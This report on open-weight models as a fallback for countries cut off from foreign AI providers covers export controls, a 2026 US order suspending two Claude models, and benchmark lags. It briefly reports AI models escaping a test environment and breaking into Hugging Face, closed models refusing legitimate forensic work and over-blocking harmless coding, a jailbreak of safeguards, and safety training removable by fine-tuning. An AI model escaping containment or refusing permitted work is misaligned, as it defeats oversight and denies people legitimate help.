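# Open-weight AI models as a fallback for countries that could lose access to foreign providers

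## How a country loses access to an AI model, and what a downloaded copy can replace

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and everyone else sends requests over the internet to a service run by the developer or a cloud company. For nearly every country, that service is foreign. According to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. The paper calls the two countries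 producer states and all the others, to varying degrees, dependent states.

An export order, a sanctions list or a change of company policy can end access to a foreign AI service within days, and each has done so since 2024. Most governments cannot solve this by building everything at home. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examine what AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips, data and skilled people, and conclude that almost no country could control all of it. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but Woodward and Rogoyski reach much the same view about frontier models. Governments therefore look for a fallback, a substitute they prepare in advance to keep chosen functions working if they lose access. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics,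 Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, expects countries to seek guarantees of access to foreign models and, in case those fail, to build up domestic capacity, some of it on modified foreign open models. These models are attractive because someone else has already paid to train them.

### Weights, and where they run

A language model is a very long calculation. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the model's weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Running a model this way is called inference, as distinct from training, and for large models it requires accelerators, specialised chips that do many multiplications at once. The code for the calculation is short, and the weights are the expensive part.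 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.

With a closed model, every request goes to a data centre, where the provider's software checks the account, and often the country the request comes from, before running the model. The customer has no working copy, so the provider can end the service simply by refusing requests. An open-weight model on local machines runs without sending requests to the developer, so it keeps working even if the developer takes down the download page or goes bankrupt. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, a company that campaigns for open weights, compares this to the difference between renting and owning.

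The comparison holds as long as the owner has somewhere to keep the copy. Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They pay a cloud company per request, and the company holds the weights on its own accelerators, often abroad. These users can lose access just as they could with a closed model, because the cloud company can turn them away and its government can order it to. A country that rents bare machines abroad and loads its own copy onto them is slightly better off, because it can move the copy, but it still needs other machines to move it to.

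Having the data centre on home soil does not guarantee access either. In February 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked how the country could protect itself if the US government used its hold over cloud services. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, replied that Microsoft was investing in data centres in Britain, would defend its government customers in American courts, and sold a product, Azure Local, that could run disconnected for a period for certain types of workload. These protections are real, but the supplier grants them and sets their limits. A local fallback in the strict sense requires the country itself to have the weights, the machines and control of the machines.

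### Export control, sanctions and commercial exit

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a general theory they called weaponised interdependence. Global networks tend to develop hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Their examples were financial messaging and the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the same pattern, with a handful of products and the clouds that serve them as the hub. Drawing on the same literature, they also predict that coercion will drive its targets to look for a way out. Milward gave the British committee the usual objection that technology is among America's greatest exports and cutting off an ally would be bad business. It would be bad business, but the companies that would lose the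 revenue do not always make the decision.

Export controls let a government cut off access to a technology by requiring a licence to supply it to foreigners. In January 2025 the United States extended these controls to model weights for the first time, covering closed models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It dropped the rule that May, before the main obligations took effect, but the legal powers behind it remained. The Commerce Department used them in June 2026 for an order that led Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to switch off two of its models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used those models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the duty fell on the model's supplier.

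When a government sanctions a person or organisation, companies within its reach must stop dealing with them. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison under the order. That May, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services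 to the court itself.

These two versions of events are compatible, because one man lost his account while the institution kept its own. Who cut him off is disputed. Milward told the British committee that the court had taken the decision, "not Microsoft". According to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, the company later asked Parliament to correct that evidence and apologised for an inaccuracy. This makes the staff's version seem more credible than Milward's.

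Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy affected a whole company. Nayara runs a refinery in Gujarat and owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft had suspended its services by 28 July. Nayara told a Delhi court that employees could not access their official email or data they needed for daily work, and it turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, to keep staff in contact, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara also complained that it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", in a statement carried by the Indian news agency PTI in *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Microsoft restored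 the service by 30 July and said it was discussing continuity with the European Union. Nayara then withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, and it remained unclear whether the European sanctions had required Microsoft, an American company, to suspend its services.

Both episodes involved email and files, not AI models. They are evidence about AI only because the same companies also sell AI. Microsoft's cloud offers around 10,000 AI services, by Milward's count, and a supplier that thinks it must cut off a customer's email is unlikely to keep selling that customer a language model.

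A company can withdraw its models from a country without a government order. In June 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told developers in China by memo that it planned to block them. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gave the date as 9 July and listed North Korea, Iran and Russia as affected too. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software call another's model.) OpenAI said it was enforcing an existing policy against traffic from regions it did not support, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that the reason for the move was unclear. China had itself long blocked ChatGPT, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes, so the July restrictions closed a workaround. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu promptly invited OpenAI's users to switch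 to their own models, but most countries have no comparable domestic developer.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's restrictions to cover who owns the customer. It bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region such as China, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic's reasons were that authoritarian governments can compel such firms to share data or help intelligence services, that some had been reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, and that they could use it to develop competing models. Some employers in a country on good terms with Washington can therefore lose access, such as a Chinese-owned factory in Europe, even though other firms there keep it.

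The three routes overlap. Nayara blamed its suspension on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, which makes it partly a business decision, and OpenAI acted while Washington was pressing for tighter limits on China. Vendors that left Russia after 2022 did so both because of sanctions and for their own reasons. For anyone planning a fallback, how long the loss lasts matters more than why it happened. Nayara needed a substitute for only a few days, and almost any working email service would do. OpenAI's block had no end date, so a substitute has to keep up with newer models for years.

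### What else the provider was doing

A customer who switches from a closed service to a downloaded weights file replaces only the computation and loses the provider's other work, most of which was out of sight. The provider fixed faults and brought in newer models, whereas a local copy stays the same until somebody changes it. The provider also ran the tools around the model, such as web search or a safe place to execute code, and had engineers to call when something broke.

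The provider also watched for abuse. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had cut off at least five covert influence operations that were using its products. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Both companies could see this because the requests passed through their machines. A ministry that hosts a model can look for abuse only in the logs it keeps.

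Many providers' safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and these do not come with the weights. A tendency to refuse dangerous requests can be part of the weights, but anyone who has the file can remove it by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. The host has to decide what to block and build its own filters. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that for a country starting with little, independent testing and the staff to operate such systems would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, on top of the cost of the machines.

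The absence of a provider's filters can sometimes be useful. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. When its staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their guardrails misclassified the forensic work as hacking. The team used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Kostanyan's World Economic Forum article uses the incident to argue for open weights, which his employer promotes, but the problem is real for defenders because a provider's filters reflect its own judgement about what customers should be doing.

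### Five conditions for a fallback

Whether a downloaded model would hold up after a withdrawal depends on five conditions, each of which comes down to a yes-or-no question.

- Possession: does the country already hold a complete copy of the weights on storage that it controls?
- Capacity: does it have enough hardware, beyond the reach of any foreign company's off switch, to run the model for the people who would need it?
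- Adequacy: does the model do the particular job well enough?
- Trust: after testing, is the country satisfied that the model has no hidden or unsafe behaviour that would rule it out for that job?
- Renewal: could the country get a newer model later, if the withdrawal lasts?

Possession is the cheapest of the five and the easiest to put off, because the weights can be downloaded now, though they may not stay available. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to assume that politics can change the availability of any open model, and to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the means to run them. They roughly estimate that running them at the scale of government and critical infrastructure would require tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

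Trust in a downloaded model is hard to establish. Outsiders can test published weights as much as they like, but nobody can predict from the weights what the model will do in every situation. The leading open-weight models of mid-2026 are also mostly Chinese, which raises questions of censorship and control for some buyers. A dependent state also has little control over whether it can get newer models, because that depends on developers continuing to publish them and governments continuing to allow it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states relying on Chinese releases as a fallback in case the United States cuts off access are exposed if China changes its policy.

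A fallback requires a copy of the weights and a machine to run them on. It can fall short on another of these conditions and still be worth having, depending on what it is used for. Hardware that can't serve the whole country may be enough for the health ministry, and a model with no successor in sight can translate documents for years. In cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting through logs, ranking software patches and reviewing code do not need a frontier model, though they call the older model's capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better. According to the Stanford program's memo, national plans often leave unresolved which uses can live with "good enough" AI and which need the frontier. Last year's model on a few servers can probably get a tax office through a two-week suspension, but it may not be enough for a team defending the power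 grid against attackers with this year's model.

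## The United States order that shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. By Friday night, nobody outside the company could use either version.

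### From the letter of 12 June to the return of Fable 5

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg obtained the text, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly ninety minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

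American export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered an Indian engineer working in California, a ministry in Delhi and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic apologised to customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and called the order a probable misunderstanding.

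Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The representatives asked who could decide to restore access, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

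Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials could name everyone who would be using it.

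Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, ending an eighteen-day ban, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 was still limited to the American organisations on the approved list. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was working with the government to extend access to its other partners in the United States and abroad.

When Fable 5 came back, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour that had worried the government. The classifier also stopped harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

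### The dispute over the jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious it was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares their accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

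Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. The Amazon report also contained one working demonstration of an attack, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, an attacker without access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from a downloaded open-weight model.

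In July, Jeffrey Kessler gave the government's fullest public defence of the order. He heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. A House committee asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the centre changed its mind or officials wanted more than strong safeguards.

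Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the June order, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Accounts also differ on how Fable 5 came back. Anthropic credits the new classifier, while SC Media UK attributes the return to a nationality-verification regime, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention.

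### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on certain exports immediately and without public consultation. Kessler told the committee that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, do not have to approve such letters. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore treats the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because the order applied to every foreigner in the world.

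Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could plausibly interest those services, but finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

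A more basic problem is that using Claude from abroad may not involve an export at all. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Claude, they receive text, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. The bureau told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both point out that this suggests lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

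A separate doctrine, the deemed export, covers foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. But the bureau explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating a chatbot's reply as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

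Commerce could respond by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this, so access arguably does leak the technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule.

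Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous ones, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak. Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

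Legion LegalTech, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The weakness of the order's legal theory gives foreign customers little reassurance. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours, because refusing would have risked prosecution while a court decided the matter.

### The diffusion rule, and what has changed since July

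The Biden administration had tried the slower route to controlling AI models when it issued the AI diffusion rule on 15 January 2025. Companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it would also have required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual additions and multiplications).

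The rule exempted published weights, so it could have restricted one model and exempted another of equal ability, depending on whether the developer had put the weights online. Export law has long made a similar exception for software already in wide circulation. Controlling published weights would also be impractical, because a licence requirement cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Khawam (2026) starts from the same fact in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that controls can then work only at other chokepoints.

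The rule would have had little effect on foreign users of a closed model, because it controlled the movement of the weights, not ordinary use of the model. In that respect, Lutnick's letter went much further than the rule, which his own department had rejected as too burdensome.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the diffusion rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in place until 19 November 2026, when a new regulation removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The remote access that the new regulation covers is to chips and servers in foreign data centres, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super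 Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains.

The written rules for anyone using an American model from abroad have barely changed since July. The control list no longer has an entry for weights, and the bureau can still send letters. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This was a warning to companies that ignore the voluntary process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, a developer can show the government a new model up to thirty days before release and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

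Congress may give such orders a clearer legal basis. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. As of late August, no committee had taken up the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. A statute could set standards and a procedure, which Anthropic and most of the legal critics wanted. It could also leave foreign customers worse off, because an order with a clear legal basis is harder to overturn.

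### Who lost access, and what they used instead

Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". All of them lost it after only three days, so few can have built much on it. Security teams had more to lose, since Mythos 5 was, by Anthropic's account, better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Axios reported that the withdrawal had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, and the University of Surrey noted that users in allied countries had no warning.

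The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for friendly governments. The institute later had another setback that involved no export order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It declined to give the institute the model for pre-release testing, though similar American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have it either.

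Most customers had an easy substitute in June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted at the time that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. A company that had moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday could return to its previous model on Friday, with the same account and software.

Sellers of alternative models saw an opportunity in the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three announcements as responses to American policy. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertising may have been a response, but training and releasing a large model takes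 more than a day or two, so Z.ai and Rio must have had theirs nearly ready before the order.

Their evidence of actual switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This large increase built up over a year and a half, and the figures do not separate the weeks after 12 June from the months before. They also leave out local copies, since requests through OpenRouter run on a hosting company's machines.

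### Was June an aberration?

Governments have decent reasons not to plan around this episode. The ban lasted eighteen days and affected one company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Both sides wanted it over quickly. Rozenshtein observed during the ban that a long one could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The legal theory was also weak enough that the Commerce Department might hesitate to try it again.

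Events in the following months count against that view. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had no comparable feud with Washington. Mythos 5.1 came next. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the June order "may be the tip of the spear". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the British institute's exclusion in September "just the start of what is to come".

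The worldwide shutdown of a popular model in a single evening may well have been a one-off. Approved lists for the strongest models have lasted, and they do not require an export order. On this evidence, a country that depends on foreign providers is more likely to get the newest models late, or never, than to lose access to all models at once.

### Guarantees, second suppliers and local copies

A paper that the University of Surrey publicised recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. This makes sense because no contract with Anthropic could have stopped the Commerce Department. But such a guarantee might not hold in an emergency. When Lutnick began restoring access on 26 June, Mythos 5 went to American organisations, and he reserved the right to change his mind. A guarantee would have to be much stronger than that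 to survive a claim of national security, and it is hard to see why Washington would sign one.

Using several providers is cheaper and needs no diplomacy. Sakana was in effect offering to be the second supplier. In June, anyone who lost Fable 5 could still have used GPT-5.5 through an OpenAI account, but not the newest models, because by the end of the month the US government was restricting those from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Having two American suppliers protects a customer from a dispute with one of them, but the same government can restrict both.

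A local open-weight copy is the only one of these remedies that works without anyone's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping one, and Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". With ninety minutes' notice, though, the weights and the computing capacity to run them would have had to be in place already. Nobody can buy and install accelerators in eighteen days, and that would hardly have been enough time to test an unfamiliar model well enough to trust it with a power grid. The period was too short for renewal of the model to matter.

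In June, a local model would have had to be very capable to serve as an adequate fallback. Opus 4.8 was still running, so most customers had no reason to switch to a local model unless it was better than Opus 4.8. The security teams that had lost Mythos 5 needed a local model that came close to the best hacking model in the world.

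## Kimi K3 measured against the closed models it would replace

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after the order that shut off Claude Fable 5. K3 scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that Anthropic's customers could still use in June, scored 157.7, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. By this measure, a country able to run K3 on its own machines would have had a model about as good as Opus 4.8 and about five points worse than Fable 5.

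Whether the five-point gap matters depends on the job, because an average over many tests can hide large differences between kinds of work. In hacking, K3 was far behind the best closed models.

### What Moonshot released

K3 accepts images as well as text and can work with about a million tokens (short fragments of text) at once. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot presented K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the first open model in the three-trillion class. Moonshot scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July, eleven days after the launch. Until then, K3 was available only as a foreign service, and Moonshot could refuse customers. By October, Lambert (2026) listed K3 among the year's main open-weight releases in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, with a link to the files on Hugging Face.

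Forkast (2026), a news site, reported that Kimi K3's licence is "Modified-MIT". The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the copyright notice. "Modified" means that Moonshot added its own terms, which have varied between models. Epoch AI's database lists the original Kimi K2 as restricted in use and the later Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted. A government should have its lawyers read K3's licence before building on the model.

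The licence covers a finished model, which a country can adapt by fine-tuning but can't rebuild. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

### The joint British and American test

On 23 July, before K3's weights were due, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This evaluation of K3's hacking ability rests on two tests.

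ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, all from after 2023. At the lowest levels, the model has to reach the faulty code and make it crash. At higher levels, it has to read and write the program's memory at will, and at the top it has to achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 earned all its credit at the lower levels and achieved code execution on none of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

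The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. K3's one success therefore shows that it can take over a small, badly protected network once someone has given it access, but not that it could break into a well-defended one such as a bank's.

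The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An ordinary customer who replaced Fable 5 with K3 would therefore have lost less than the measured gap, because Fable 5 already blocked much of this work. The measured gap is closer to the real loss for the approved organisations that lost Mythos 5, which had lighter safeguards.

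The second caveat is that K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error. The two institutes normally calculate this score from many tasks across several benchmarks, but the way K3 was hosted limited what they could run, so its score comes from ExploitBench alone. This caveat doesn't apply to the separate results, such as the zero out of 41.

### Turning a score into months

A gap of five points means little to most people, so analysts convert it into time. They take the open model's score, look for the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. Epoch AI's figures for K3 and the closed record-holders before it make a convenient example:

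- GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026: 156.2
- GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026: 158.6
- Kimi K3, 16 July 2026: 157.3

K3 beats GPT-5.3 Codex but not GPT-5.4 Pro, so the best closed models passed K3's level on 5 March, 133 days (about 4.4 months) before K3 came out.

That number is uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the closed models' scores held fixed, the gap is 84 days at the top of that range and 217 days at the bottom. The gap also depends on the index used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, counts back from the day K3's weights became public, 27 July, and gives a gap of 95 days. That leads back to 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so K3 had apparently caught up with GPT-5.5 on that index, though it fell just short on Epoch's.

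Averaging the gap between open-weight and closed models over many days gives a steadier figure than measuring it for one model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured how much earlier an equally capable closed model had come out. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

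The gap between open and closed models can be well above or below its average at any time, because it widens with each closed release and shrinks when a good open-weight model comes out. In early July, the best open-weight model on Epoch's list was GLM-5.2, more than ten points behind Fable 5. K3 halved that gap. A country that had copied the best open weights a month earlier would have had a noticeably worse model.

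### Why some estimates are twice as long

Epoch's estimate of an average four-month lag depends on a generous rule. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its data many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a statistical tie was enough. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

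Another way to measure the gap is to take one benchmark at a time and count the months between when the first closed model reaches a given score, say 40%, and when the first open model does. About 110 such measurements across seventeen benchmarks give a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret. The public figure roughly agrees with Epoch's, but the private one is about twice as long.

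The most likely reason is that developers of open models train them to do well on public tests. Test questions end up in the training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its public scores look good. Epoch says its own estimate may understate the true gap for the same reason. In June, CAISI used its own evaluations and judged GLM-5.2 to be about level overall with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

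Private tests may overstate the gap, though. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and some of those companies introduce faults that lower the scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck, which makes the open models look further behind.

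Public benchmarks don't include a ministry's paperwork, so the private figure is probably safer for planning. If K3 resembles earlier open models, a cautious official in July 2026 would have expected it to perform like a good closed model from autumn 2025. The hosting problem also applies to a government that sets up its own copy, since it can make the same mistakes as a hosting company.

### The gap in December 2026

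Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Raschka found that it was the best open-weight model on 3 December, with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier.

The gap with closed models was 64 days when the K3.1 Pro weights came out. 29 days later it had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A government that won't use Chinese weights is therefore roughly three months further behind.

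Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. That would matter less for a fallback than for competition between companies, because a fallback only has to replace the models a country could use before it lost access.

### Jobs an older model can still do

Researchers test models on mathematics, coding and hacking far more than on routine government office work, so there is little direct evidence of how well K3 translates letters, summarises case files or sorts security logs. The best guide is how well closed models did these tasks when they were at K3's current level. A ministry that was satisfied with its closed model's translations in autumn 2025 has good reason to expect K3 to manage the same work, at least between widely spoken languages.

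Mozilla offers a more general dividing line, based on how long a task would take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the closed model can take on tasks longer by a factor of

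2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74.

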